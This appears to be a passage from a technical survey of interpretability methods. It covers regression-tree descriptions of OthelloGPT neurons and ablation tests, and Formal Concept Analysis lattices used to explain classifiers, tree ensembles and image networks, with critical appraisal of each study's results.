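Researchers know the rules of Othello exactly, although nobody programmed them into OthelloGPT. They can therefore check whether a proposed description of a neuron matches something that matters in the game. They can't do this for a network that diagnoses heart disease, because there are no equally exact rules to check against.

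The network also seems to keep track of the board, although it never sees one. Li and colleagues found this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal values. Their linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time when classifying each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each square as "mine" (the player about to move), "yours" (the opponent) or "empty". With these labels, linear probes reached over 99% accuracy in the later layers.

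Nanda and colleagues also shifted the internal values so that a disc would count as the other player's. The network's predicted moves then fitted the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the shift. The network therefore uses these categories, so it is sensible to write the trees in terms of them.

### From a neuron's activation to a rule

OthelloGPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations over 6,000 games and fitted a regression tree, whose leaves give a number instead of a class, to each neuron. Each tree can split on any of 320 yes-or-no features: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, theirs or empty, which square the last move filled, and which discs it flipped. The trees are at most four splits deep, so each has at most 16 leaves. In a trial with similar trees,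 using 30,000 games instead of 6,000 brought only marginal gains.

Neuron 421 in layer 1, which earlier researchers had deciphered by hand, is an example of the kind of rule involved. It is active when the last move was A4 and there are discs on both B4 and C4. As a tree, the rule would look like this:

```
A4 just played?
|-- no:  low activation
|-- yes: B4 empty?
         |-- yes: low activation
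         |-- no:  C4 empty?
                  |-- yes: low activation
                  |-- no:  high activation
```

When active, the neuron shifts the network's internal board towards "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4. This is usually sensible, because a disc placed on A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 between itself and one on D4, and all four then belong to the player who just moved. But it is only a rule of thumb, because A4 may have been legal because of a different line, and the discs on B4 and C4 may not have changed colour.

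To turn a tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues first split its leaves into high and low groups at the threshold that minimizes variation within the groups. Each path to a high leaf becomes an AND of its conditions, and the neuron's description is an OR of these paths. They then merge conditions on the same square, so "E2 is not theirs" and "E2 is not empty" become "E2 is mine". The merging they describe would not remove an unnecessary condition on a different square, like the "not b" in the two-of-three tree.

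With these descriptions, users can search for neurons by board pattern. For example, entering "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal, lists the neurons whose rules the pattern satisfies.

### How well the trees fit

In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. A tree just above this cutoff leaves almost 30% of the variance in its neuron's activation unexplained. Layers 5 and 6, which earlier work had linked to the choice of legal moves, had the most neurons that trees could describe.

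Singh and colleagues compared the trees with two other methods. Lasso regression predicts the activation with a weighted sum of features and pushes most of the weights to zero. RIPPER, a rule learner, joins conditions with AND to predict only whether a neuron is on, defined here as an activation above 10% of its maximum. The trees had higher R² scores than lasso, and an on-or-off version of the trees had higher F1 scores than RIPPER.

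The trees' advantage over lasso would be expected if neurons respond to combinations of conditions. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when three independent conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds half the time. A tree with three questions predicts the activation perfectly. The best weighted sum has an R² of only 0.43, because each condition that holds raises its prediction by the same amount, whether or not the others hold.

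A good fit does not prove that a neuron responds to the squares named in its tree, because the states of neighbouring squares are related. Singh and colleagues therefore also examined each neuron's incoming weights. If these point in the same direction as the probe for "D1 is theirs", the neuron takes in that information. The most important features in the trees matched the features found from the weights better than the most important features from lasso or RIPPER did.

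### Replacing neurons with their trees

In the first causal test, Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of all neurons above the 0.7 cutoff with the predictions of those neurons' trees, layer by layer, and left the rest of the network running. They excluded layer 7, which appears to do a final clean-up of the output. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities changed little. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

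The later layers can evidently work with the tree's prediction in place of the real activation, which a comparison of outputs can't show. The drop after removing these neurons also shows that they matter to the answer, which a good fit alone would not.

A tree could still pass this test with the wrong features. If two squares nearly always have the same owner, a tree that splits on one could successfully replace a neuron that responds to the other.

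### Switching off the neurons for one pattern

The second test is more specific. If a tree correctly describes a neuron as active when a certain diagonal makes H3 legal, switching the neuron off should lower the probability of H3 in those positions, but should have much less effect when a row makes H3 legal instead.

For each of the 60 squares, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly picked one as the target and used the other as the control. They then found the neurons whose rules match the target and set those neurons to zero, both in positions from 500 test games that had only the target pattern and in positions from those games that had only the control.

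| Result | All 60 squares: target | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: target | 48 outer squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the square's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases below 10% of original probability | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share below 5% | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Share below 1% | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

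On the 48 outer squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value about ten times as often with the target pattern as with the control. Over all 60 squares, it did so about four times as often. Singh and colleagues excluded the 12 squares around the centre after seeing weaker results there, so the fourfold difference is the fairer summary. They suggest that neurons for the central squares share more of their behaviour.

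The control tests whether the neurons simply raise the probability of H3 whenever it is legal, in which case switching them off would do equal damage in both groups. The difference between the groups supports the explanation of both when the neurons are active and which move they promote. However, the test compares two patterns using the same set of neurons. Switching off an equal number of other neurons that are active in the same positions would show how much of the damage is specific to the neurons the trees picked out.

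### What the trees leave unexplained

The effect is small in absolute terms. Even on the outer squares, the probability stayed above 1% of its original value in 92% of target cases, and above 10% in about two thirds. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways to predict the same moves.

Some of this may come from the test. An inner square has lines running in eight directions, and the test excludes only positions that contain the one control pattern. The network should keep predicting H3 if a third line also makes it legal.

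Separate evidence also suggests that the network has more than one method. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board could be read correctly with the earliest at which the legal moves could. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer, so the network must sometimes find them without the complete board. One possible shortcut late in the game is to predict the empty squares, since most of them are legal. But altering the internal board changed the predictions even in the endgame, which suggests that several methods work side by side.

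The other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 have no tree above the cutoff. Singh and colleagues give several possible reasons. A neuron may follow a rule with five conditions, which is too many for a tree limited to four tests in a row, or it may respond to a quantity that varies continuously. Some calculations may also be spread over many neurons that can't be interpreted individually.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, investigated why trees fail, using a smaller network for a 6 × 6 board. The trees describe sparse units, which a second network learns so that only a few are active at once. Each tree had some 700 features available and could apply up to ten tests in a row. Zhang then tried random forests of 100 trees each. For units that replace a layer's neurons, a forest succeeded where a single tree failed in 13.3% of cases, and both failed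 in 13.1%. For units that describe the values passed from layer to layer, the figures were 7.7% and 20.0%. Zhang concludes that the main obstacle is missing features, not the simplicity of the trees. The results for the second kind of unit support this, but for the first kind the two causes are about equally common.

Zhang also ran a more demanding causal test, which checked whether the rules could predict which new move would appear and not only which moves would disappear. One unit was active when the last move was square 32, and another when it was square 18. Zhang swapped their values in a position where the last move was 32. As the rules predicted, the probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All of Zhang's interventions use a single game, so they don't show how often such a swap would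 work.

Maar (2025) reports a less successful test in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. Maar matched neurons to rules about which discs a move flips. One neuron in layer 1, for example, seemed to detect moves that flip a diagonal line of discs ending at C2. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the rest to their average activation. If the rules were enough to explain the flips, the network should still have made them. In most layers, it did no better than when every neuron was set to its average. It did better only in later layers, where many neurons had matching rules and so kept their actual activations.

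Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, and notes that a programming error is possible. The result is compatible with those of Singh and colleagues, who left the rest of the network running and showed that the neurons contribute to the answer. Maar tested whether the matched neurons were sufficient on their own. Maar's matching was also cruder, since it required only a large enough difference in a neuron's average activation when the rule applied.

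### Feature-Guided Analysis: from neurons to named features

Feature-Guided Analysis fits trees in the opposite direction, starting from a feature that a person has named, such as a straight line in a handwritten digit, and looking for neuron activations that indicate it. The original study applied it to a network that tracks the centre line of a runway and to one that detects objects on the road. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) replicated the study with new data, because the original code and the runway images are not public. The new data were MNIST digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma.

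The method records a layer's activations for each image, labels the image by whether it has the feature, and fits a tree that predicts the label from the activations. A path through the tree might require neuron 15's activation to be at most 0.68 and neuron 9's to be at most 0.34. A path counts as a rule only if all the training images at its leaf have the same label, and the replication evaluates the rule that covers the most images with the feature. The rule's precision is the share of images satisfying it that have the feature, and its recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy it.

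| Task | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway (original study) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Road (original study) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| Digits (replication) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma (replication) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The rules in the replication are almost always right when they apply, but they miss about half the cases. Recall depends heavily on the network. With other networks for the same tasks, recall reached 82.3% on digits and 84.0% on lymphoma, while precision hardly changed.

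The high precision is less impressive than it looks. The network chooses its answer from the scores of ten neurons in its last layer, one for each digit, and for six of the digits the best rule begins with that digit's own neuron. From such a rule we learn little more than that the network recognises a 3 when its score for 3 is high. For lymphoma, Formica and colleagues kept only image patches that a network had classified with more than 95% confidence, which removed the doubtful cases.

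They also tried all 375 combinations of two, three or four digits as features. The best rule for "1 or 6" covered 94% of the training images with those digits, while the best rule for "6 or 9" covered only 88%, although 6 and 9 look more alike to a person. Formica and colleagues infer that the network's reasoning does not follow human reasoning. But the result shows only that one set of thresholds can separate most 1s and 6s from the other digits, not that the network uses this grouping. Testing that would require changing the activations, as in the OthelloGPT experiments, and the replication did not do this.

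In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) raised recall by joining several rules for the same feature with OR. Because the paths of a tree never overlap, the recall of the combination is the sum of the separate recalls. On the first digit network, using ten rules instead of one raised average recall from 59.6% to 85.3% and lowered precision only from 99.7% to 98.8%. But the average description grew from about 20 conditions to almost 200, and covering at least 95% of the training images required about 780 conditions.

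The replication describes rules of around 23 conditions as compact enough for engineers to interpret, but no engineers tested this. A description with 780 conditions is hardly readable. Singh and colleagues' trees have at most 64 conditions, from 16 paths of four conditions each, so they can't describe a neuron whose rule needs more.

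## Lattices built from a classifier's answers, and how they relate to trees

Formal Concept Analysis can explain a classifier from its answers alone, as TREPAN does. The first step is to run the classifier on a set of inputs and build a formal context with a row for each input, a column for each feature and an extra column for each class. The table for the two-of-three unit had this form, with "yes" as the extra column. Any implication that ends in a class column is an if-then rule about the classifier.

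### Sufficient sets of features

In a table, a set S of features is sufficient for a class k when every row that has all the features in S also has k, written S′ ⊆ {k}′. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The unit's prime implicants ab, ac and bc are minimal sufficient sets.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) uses the term "sufficient reason" for a minimal set of the input's properties that suffices for the decision. Minimal means that no property can be dropped, so a sufficient reason need not be the shortest one. In an example from *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, one decision has two sufficient reasons, "x1 and x4" and "x2, x3 and x4". The second is longer, but all three of its properties are needed.

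*ASTERYX* (2022) defines a sufficient reason as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the remaining features take. A table can confirm this only for the rows it contains. Leaving out rows never makes a sufficient set fail the check, but it can let insufficient ones pass. Without the row 100, for example, a alone passes for "yes", so ab and ac no longer count as minimal. Explanations from a sample therefore tend to include too few features to guarantee the prediction.

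*ASTERYX* avoids sampling by writing the classifier as a logical formula. The unit answers "yes" when (a or b), (a or c) and (b or c) are all true. For the input 001, which gets "no", a solver adds the facts "not a", "not b" and "c" and looks for a minimal set of these facts that contradicts the formula. "Not a" and "not b" contradict "a or b", so they are together a sufficient reason for "no". This reasoning covers all possible inputs, but it requires a formula that matches the classifier. In *Symbolic Explanations for Multi-Label Classification*, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues apply the same kind of solver to classifiers that can give one input several labels.

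### Explaining several labels at once

Radja, Djouadi and Tabia (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis*, use a lattice for the same purpose. The classifiers they explain can give one item several labels, such as "Python" and "MySQL" for a question on the programming site Stack Overflow. For each label, they look for the minimal sets of features that are sufficient to produce it, which they call decisive attribute sets. The union of these sets, which they call the label's significant attribute set, shows which features matter for the label at all.

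Their method explains one input at a time:

1. Find the input's nearest neighbours in the data and run the classifier on them.
2. Build a formal context with a column for each pair of a label and a feature. A question gets a cross under "MySQL–database" if it contains the word "database" and the classifier labels it MySQL.
3. Compute all the formal concepts. Discard any that has the same labels as another but more features and fewer inputs.
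4. Read the decisive sets from the formal concepts that remain.

Their small example has six inputs, with features and labels renamed here to avoid confusion with the unit's:

| Input | Features | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | f1, f2 | L1, L3 |
| x2 | f1 | L1 |
| x3 | f1, f3 | L1 |
| x4 | f3 | L2 |
| x5 | f1, f2, f3 | L1, L3 |
| x6 | f1, f2 | L1, L3 |

The paired context has seven formal concepts, and three remain after the reduction. One of the discarded concepts covers x3 and x5, which share the label L1 and the features f1 and f3. Another formal concept links f1 alone to L1 for five inputs, so f3 adds nothing. This is sensible, but the decisive sets that result do not match the definition:

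| Label | Decisive set reported | Minimal sufficient sets in the table |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | f1 | f1; f2 |
| L2 | f3 | none |
| L3 | f1, f2 | f2 |

The set for L2 is wrong, because x3 and x5 both have f3 and neither gets L2. Having f3 and lacking f1 distinguishes x4, but the method considers only features that are present. Radja and colleagues mention absent features as future work. The set for L3 is too large, since every input with f2 gets L3.

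The first error comes from the paired columns. The cell for x3 under "L2–f3" is empty because x3 has f3 but not L2. The cell for x2 is empty because x2 doesn't have f3. Only x3 is a counterexample to "f3 implies L2", but the column doesn't distinguish between the two cases. A context with separate columns for features and labels would distinguish them, and its implications would give the correct sets.

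Another problem arises when a label appears in several of the remaining formal concepts. For each input that belongs to some but not all of these concepts, the method combines the features of every concept that contains it. Combining sets can't make them smaller, so the result may not be minimal. Radja and colleagues illustrate this step with 14 patients, nine symptoms and four diseases. They report two decisive sets for COVID, one with three symptoms and one with the same three plus two more. In their table, headache alone is enough, because the seven patients with headaches are exactly the seven predicted to have COVID.

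The patient examples are best read as an illustration of the arithmetic, because four patients have identical symptoms but four different combinations of predicted diseases. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input could not produce those predictions.

The method also scores each feature's importance for a label. It takes the inputs with that label that the remaining formal concepts cover, and calculates the share that belong to a concept containing both the feature and the label. For the lung disease COPD, a loose cough scores 1, wheezing 0.5 and shortness of breath 0.25. But inputs without the label don't affect the score. Fever and headache both score 1 for COVID, although four patients not predicted to have COVID also have a fever.

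### How many sets a reader gets

Radja and colleagues tested the method on about 500 Stack Overflow questions (100 word features, five labels), 10,806 Yelp reviews (671 features, five labels) and aviation safety reports (500 features, 22 labels). The classifiers were a random forest (which combines the votes of many trees), an ensemble of smaller tree-based models, and a nearest-neighbour method. The procedure would also work on a neural network, but none of the experiments used one.

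For one Stack Overflow question, the random forest labelled 36 of the 50 neighbours examined "MySQL". The method found 17 decisive sets for this label. The most common was the single word "sqlalchemy", the name of a database tool, which accounted for nine neighbours. "Mysql", "pymysql" and "database" accounted for three each. "Login", "change" and the pair "position, can" each came from a single neighbour. Six of the 17 sets can't be minimal because they contain another set on the list. For example, "database, python" contains "database".

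Each decisive set becomes a rule, such as "if 'sqlalchemy', then MySQL", with a coverage of 9/50, or 18%. Coverage counts the neighbours that support a rule but not those that contain the word without getting the label, and anyone relying on the rule needs to know both. The list for the label "Python" includes the single word "mysql". Every question labelled "Python" in this neighbourhood was also labelled "MySQL", so the method can't distinguish what leads to each label.

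The lists also grow quickly as the number of neighbours increases. Over ten questions, the random forest averaged about 1 decisive set for "MySQL" with ten neighbours, 15 with 50 and 43 with 100. On Yelp, the nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 87 decisive sets for good food with 100 neighbours. That is nearly one set per neighbour, so a reader could just as easily look at the neighbours themselves.

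Computing time depended on the data. With 100 neighbours, the Stack Overflow explanations took about 0.2 seconds, while the slowest classifier on the aviation reports took 20 minutes.

The lattice describes the classifier, because every label in the context is the classifier's prediction. Radja and colleagues claim high local fidelity, but they report only the number of sets, the share of features used and the time. They could have measured fidelity by applying the rules to nearby inputs outside the table, which would probably also have exposed the missing counterexamples.

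### Second classifiers beside a network

Two other studies do use neural networks, but they build their lattices from the true labels, not the network's answers. In *Using Formal Concept Analysis to Explain Black Box Deep Learning Classification Models* (2019), Sangroya, Anantaram and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 540 samples, and tested it on 150, to predict diabetes from measurements such as blood pressure, body mass index and age. They turned the measurements into yes-or-no attributes using ranges from a medical ontology, a structured description of the field's terms. For instance, a diastolic blood pressure below 70 counts as low.

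The method then builds one lattice from the training patients with diabetes and another from those without. It assigns a new patient the class of the lattice that has a matching intent. To explain a prediction, it changes one feature at a time and checks whether the lattice classifier's answer changes, without running the network on the altered patient.

| | Network | Lattice classifier |
|---|---|---|
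| Accuracy | 70% | 73% |
| Precision | 77% | 72% |
| Recall | 63% | 90% |

Sangroya and colleagues do not report how often the two classifiers agree, but the lattice classifier recognises 90% of the patients with diabetes and the network only 63%, so they must disagree on at least 27% of these patients. When they disagree, the algorithm still uses the lattice classifier to explain the case, but reverses the class to which it credits each feature.

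The feature scores are hard to interpret even when the two agree. Blood pressure scores highest for diabetes, at 16.4%, and age lowest, at 5.4%. But in the published algorithm, a feature counts towards one class if changing it alters the answer and towards the other if it doesn't, so a feature with no effect still counts towards a class.

Khatri, Yin and Deogun (2024), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Medical Image Classification by Integrating Formal Concept Analysis*, connect the lattice more closely to the network. They used convolutional neural networks to classify images of tissue as benign or malignant. They applied the same threshold to the outputs of the 16 units just before a network's final classification step, which gave each image 16 yes-or-no features. They kept the number of features low because the number of possible formal concepts doubles with each added feature.

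The lattice then replaces the final classification step. Each formal concept gets the most common true label among the training images in its extent. For a new image, the classifier finds the intent that differs from the image's features in the fewest places and returns that formal concept's label. An image can therefore get a formal concept's label while lacking some of that concept's features, so the lattice's if-then rules do not fully describe even this second classifier.

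On the Warwick-QU data set of 165 colon tissue images, the lattice classifier was more accurate than the network with all three designs:

| Network design | Network alone | With the lattice classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 61.90% | 69.04% |
| VGG16 | 78.57% | 80.95% |
| Inception v3 | 80.95% | 95.23% |

These percentages fit a test set of only 42 images, so the gain in the last row amounts to six images. That figure is also doubtful. Khatri and colleagues report that the Inception v3 version recognised all the malignant images and 81% of the benign ones. The test set had equal numbers of both, so the accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the 90.4% they state for the lattice they draw.

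On BreakHis, a set of 7,909 breast tissue images, the lattice classifier was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than Inception v3 at three magnifications and 9.6 points more accurate at the highest.

The more the lattice classifier outperforms the network, the less it can serve as an explanation of the network. If one classifier is right on 95% of images and the other on 81%, they disagree on at least 14%, so fidelity can't exceed 86%. With the corrected accuracy, the limit is about 90%. The lattice could still be useful as a classifier if people can understand its features. One of its rules is that features j and o together indicate benign tissue, but the letters stand for units of the network, and a pathologist can't look for j in an image. Khatri and colleagues suggest adding heat maps that show which parts of an image the network responds to.

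### A tree is one selection from a lattice

Dudyrev and Kuznetsov (2021), in *Decision Concept Lattice vs. Decision Trees and Random Forests*, show how to translate between the rules of a tree and the formal concepts of a lattice. They treat each node of a tree as a rule whose premise is the set of conditions on the path to that node. To close a premise, one finds the objects that meet its conditions and then every attribute those objects share. Together, these objects and attributes form a formal concept.

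For the two-of-three tree, the context needs columns for negated attributes, because the tree also has branches such as "not b". With "yes" and "no" included, this is the lattice of 36 formal concepts. Closing the tree's 11 premises gives:

| Conditions on the path | Intent after closing | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | all eight inputs |
| a | a | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| a, b | a, b, yes | 110, 111 |
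| a, not b | a, not b | 100, 101 |
| a, not b, c | a, not b, c, yes | 101 |
| a, not b, not c | a, not b, not c, no | 100 |
| not a | not a | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| not a, b | not a, b | 010, 011 |
| not a, b, c | not a, b, c, yes | 011 |
| not a, b, not c | not a, b, not c, no | 010 |
| not a, not b | not a, not b, no | 000, 001 |

Dudyrev and Kuznetsov prove that these formal concepts have the same order as the nodes of the tree. If one node lies below another, its formal concept lies below the other's. If two nodes are on different branches, one requires some attribute and the other its negation, so neither formal concept lies below the other. Adding the formal concept with an empty extent at the bottom turns the tree into a lattice that contains 12 of the 36 formal concepts.

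The other 24 contain information that the tree leaves out. In the tree, the input 111 passes through three nodes and ends at "a, b". In the full lattice it belongs to 12 formal concepts, including {a, b, yes}, {a, c, yes} and {b, c, yes}, which together give all three sufficient reasons for the answer. The last of these still gives the answer when a is unknown, whereas the tree can't get past its root without the value of a.

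Unnecessary conditions in the tree's rules also show up in the lattice. The path "a, not b, c" becomes a formal concept that covers only 101. Removing "not b" gives the more general concept {a, c, yes}, which lies above it and also covers 111. The tree doesn't contain this concept because 111 already belongs to the leaf "a, b", and a tree's leaves can't overlap.

One can also build a tree from a lattice. In *Inducing decision trees via concept lattices*, Belohlavek and colleagues treat a lattice as a collection of overlapping trees and build a decision tree by choosing formal concepts as its nodes. All twelve trees for the unit lie within the same 36 formal concepts, and four of the trees share {a, b, yes}. The lattice thus shows the choices available to a tree learner, although building it first can take a lot of computation.

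Dudyrev and Kuznetsov use their translation to build a new classifier. They train several trees on the true labels, close all the premises and combine the resulting formal concepts. Each concept predicts the average label of the objects in its extent. When a new object matches several formal concepts and none is more specific than the others, the classifier averages their predictions.

Their example predicts whether a mango is a fruit, based on seven other objects. The mango is green, oval and smooth. The only other object that is both green and oval is a kiwi, which gives a prediction of 1. The other smooth, oval objects are a plum and an egg, which give 1/2. The average of the two predictions is 3/4. A tree would send the mango to a single leaf, so the reader would see only one of these comparisons.

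On eight classification tasks, lattices built from ten trees had F1 scores that averaged 0.05 below the best method on each task. An ordinary forest of five trees also averaged 0.05 below, and a single tree averaged 0.09 below. Dudyrev and Kuznetsov also tried a lattice of the 100 most "stable" formal concepts, which are selected without using the labels. It averaged 0.52 below the best method on the four tasks for which they report its results. A small part of a lattice can evidently predict well if trees select it, but some other parts predict poorly.

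### Lattice views of a random forest

*Conceptual Views on Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Hanika and Hirth, 2023) uses lattices to explain random forests, not neural networks. A forest is hard to read because its answer depends on many trees with different roots. Merging them into one tree tends to produce a very large tree.

They define several formal contexts for a tree, called views. The rows are always the data objects, but the columns differ. The table shows which crosses the input 110 would get from the two-of-three tree. It also gives the approximate number of formal concepts that the views reached in an experiment with forests of two to ten trees. The experiment used a data set of 1,728 cars, described by features such as price, safety and maintenance cost, and sorted into two classes.

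| View | Columns | Crosses for 110 | Formal concepts on the car data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf view | leaves | leaf "a, b" | 5,000 |
| Tree view | all nodes | root, "a", "a, b" | 15,000 |
| Tree predicate view | conditions tested on the object's path | a, b | 80,000 |
| Interordinal predicate view | all conditions in the tree that the object meets | a, b, not c | 200,000 |

For a single tree, the tree view is Dudyrev and Kuznetsov's translation. The two predicate views are new and use the conditions themselves as columns, so they can show what leaves on distant branches have in common. A forest's table combines the tables of all its trees, and trees that test the same condition share a column.

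Hanika and Hirth also use the tree predicate view to find shorter descriptions of a leaf, but these can be wrong. In the two-of-three tree, "not b, c" appears to describe a "yes" leaf because it matches only the input 101 in this view. But the input 001 also has "not b" and c, and the tree answers "no" for it. The view doesn't match 001 to this description because the tree classifies 001 without asking about c.

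The same problem affects their example, a tree that decides from the weather whether to play tennis. They propose that when the outlook is unknown, a windy and humid day can go to a leaf labelled "no". But their data include a windy, humid and overcast day labelled "yes". The interordinal predicate view would reveal the conflict, because it records every condition that holds, whether or not the tree tested it.

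None of the lattices in the table is small enough to read. For their main demonstration, Hanika and Hirth trained a forest of 100 trees with no limit on depth, and then reduced the tree predicate view in several steps:

- They grouped the 1,728 cars into clusters and kept one representative of each, 19 cars in all.
- They kept only conditions on the four features that mattered most to the forest's accuracy.
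- They drew a separate diagram for each class.
- They dropped formal concepts that covered fewer than five cars in the positive class or three in the negative class.

This left two diagrams with 25 formal concepts each. In the positive diagram, one formal concept groups five cars with at least a high price and at least medium safety. The longest chain from general to specific has three formal concepts in the positive diagram and five in the negative one. Hanika and Hirth conclude that the positive diagram is easier to understand, but they did not test this on readers.

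Reducing the data to 19 cars, about 1% of the total, makes the diagrams readable, but a rule that holds for those cars may fail for the rest. From one diagram, Hanika and Hirth read that at least medium safety implies at least medium maintenance cost. The full data set contains every combination of its six input features, so no such implication can hold across it. The rule must come from looking at one class or from the choice of cars.

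The diagrams show which conditions the trees tested and the true classes of the cars, but they also omit how the forest combines the trees' 100 votes into one answer. Hanika and Hirth suggest that surrogate methods could benefit from their views. To explain a neural network this way, one would first have to train a forest to reproduce the network's answers, and the forest's errors would add to the information lost in the reduction.

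## Conceptual views: a lattice of the last hidden layer

A formal context can have neurons as its columns instead of input features. Its lattice then shows which inputs activate the same neurons. *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding* (Endres, Földiák and Priss, 2008) used this method on recordings of neurons in a part of a monkey's brain that responds to faces and other complex shapes. In 2022, Hanika and Hirth built lattices from the last hidden layer of artificial networks that classify images.

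### Lattices from a monkey's neurons

In a longer account of the same work, Endres, Földiák and Priss (2010), in *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding*, introduce the idea with four pictures and three imaginary neurons:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey face | × | × | |
| Monkey hand | | × | |
| Human face | × | | |
| Spider | | | × |

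Neuron 1 responds to faces and neuron 2 to monkeys. A monkey face activates both, so its formal concept lies below both the face concept and the monkey concept. Earlier researchers sorted such data into trees, where a monkey face could belong to only one of the two groups.

The real recordings covered 26 neurons and a set of 1,704 images, including heads, bodies, fruit, landscapes and cartoons. The monkey saw each image for 55 milliseconds, with no gap before the next. Endres and colleagues chose 16 neurons with recorded responses to the same 310 images. They gave an image a cross under a neuron if the neuron's response to it had a probability above 0.5 of belonging to that neuron's higher range of activity.

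In the resulting lattice, human and cartoon faces tend to be near the top, where a formal concept requires only a few active neurons. Individual monkey faces and the faces of the monkey's caregivers are near the bottom, with seven or more active neurons. Endres and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the monkey's brain represents familiar and important faces in more detail. To check that the order did not depend on the cut-off of 0.5, they gave each of three neurons that respond to faces three columns, for probabilities above 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Cartoon faces still appeared only at the top.

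In another part of the data, one group of formal concepts contained faces and another contained mostly round things. The concepts below both groups contained round faces. Most neurons' columns did not imply one another, so knowing that one neuron was active rarely settled whether another was. Endres and colleagues conclude that each neuron adds a largely independent condition on what the monkey is seeing. But the recordings come from one neuron at a time, so they can't show whether the brain uses these combinations. Endres and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with neurons recorded together.

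The researchers also used random data to show how the lattice depends on the share of neurons that respond to each image. With ten images and ten neurons, if each image activates a different single neuron, the lattice has ten formal concepts side by side, plus one at the top and one at the bottom. If each image activates five of the ten neurons, the sets of active neurons overlap in many ways, and the lattice becomes much larger and deeper. A reader also has to check more neurons to identify an image. The artificial networks have this dense kind of lattice.

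### Images and classes in the same space

In the last step of an image classifier, each class has one weight for each neuron of the last hidden layer. The class's total is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Many networks also add a constant for each class, called its bias. The classifier outputs the class with the highest total.

Hanika and Hirth turn this step into two tables. The object view has a row for each image and contains the activations. The class view has a row for each class and contains the weights. Both have the same columns, one for each neuron, so one can measure the distance between an image and a class. Here is a made-up example with three neurons:

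| Row | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total for the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 | |
| Apple | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.19 |
| Plum | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.25 |

The network answers "apple". Apple is also the closer class, at a distance of 0.57 compared with 1.71 for plum.

Hanika and Hirth tested the views on 24 published networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They assigned each image the class nearest to it and measured fidelity, the proportion of images for which this class matched the network's output. Fidelity was at least 0.935 for 22 of the networks and reached 0.999 for ResNet152V2. The exceptions were NASNetLarge, at 0.880, and MobileNetV1, at 0.575.

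Some algebra explains why most of these figures are so high. If a is the image's row and w the class's row, the squared distance between them is

|a − w|² = |a|² − 2(a · w) + |w|²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the largest a · w − |w|²/2. The network picks the class with the largest a · w + b, where b is the bias, so the two rules differ only in a constant for each class. When activations are large, as in ResNet152V2, where they average 94, the constants hardly matter. MobileNetV1 has by far the most varied biases of the 24 networks, which may be why its nearest class so often differs from the network's choice. Using the angle between the rows instead of the distance lowered fidelity for all 24 networks, to 0.314 for ResNet152V2, because the angle does not depend on the length of a class's row of weights.

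The numerical view is faithful to the network's last step mainly because it contains the same numbers. It is no easier to read than the network, since a row for ResNet152V2 has 2,048 values.

The views allow comparisons between networks whose neurons don't correspond. Hanika and Hirth use the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one table with the distances within another, so individual neurons don't have to be matched first. Two networks are similar by this measure if they place the same images, or the same classes, in similar positions relative to each other.

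### What thresholds keep and lose

To apply FCA, Hanika and Hirth scale the numbers with a threshold. Each neuron gets two columns, a positive one for values above the threshold and a negative one for values below it. A layer of 16 neurons therefore gives 32 columns, and each row has a cross in half of them.

In the example, with a threshold of zero, the image is positive on neurons 1 and 3 and negative on neuron 2. Apple has the same three signs, while plum matches the image only on neuron 1, so apple is still the nearest class.

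The result depends on having both positive and negative activations. A layer of ReLU units, for example, might produce activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for an image. The network still classifies the image as apple, with a total of 0.79 against 0.25. But all three signs are positive, so apple and plum each match two of them, and the signs no longer determine the answer.

On the ImageNet networks, thresholds did far more damage than this:

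| Network | Activation function | Fidelity before thresholds | Fidelity after thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
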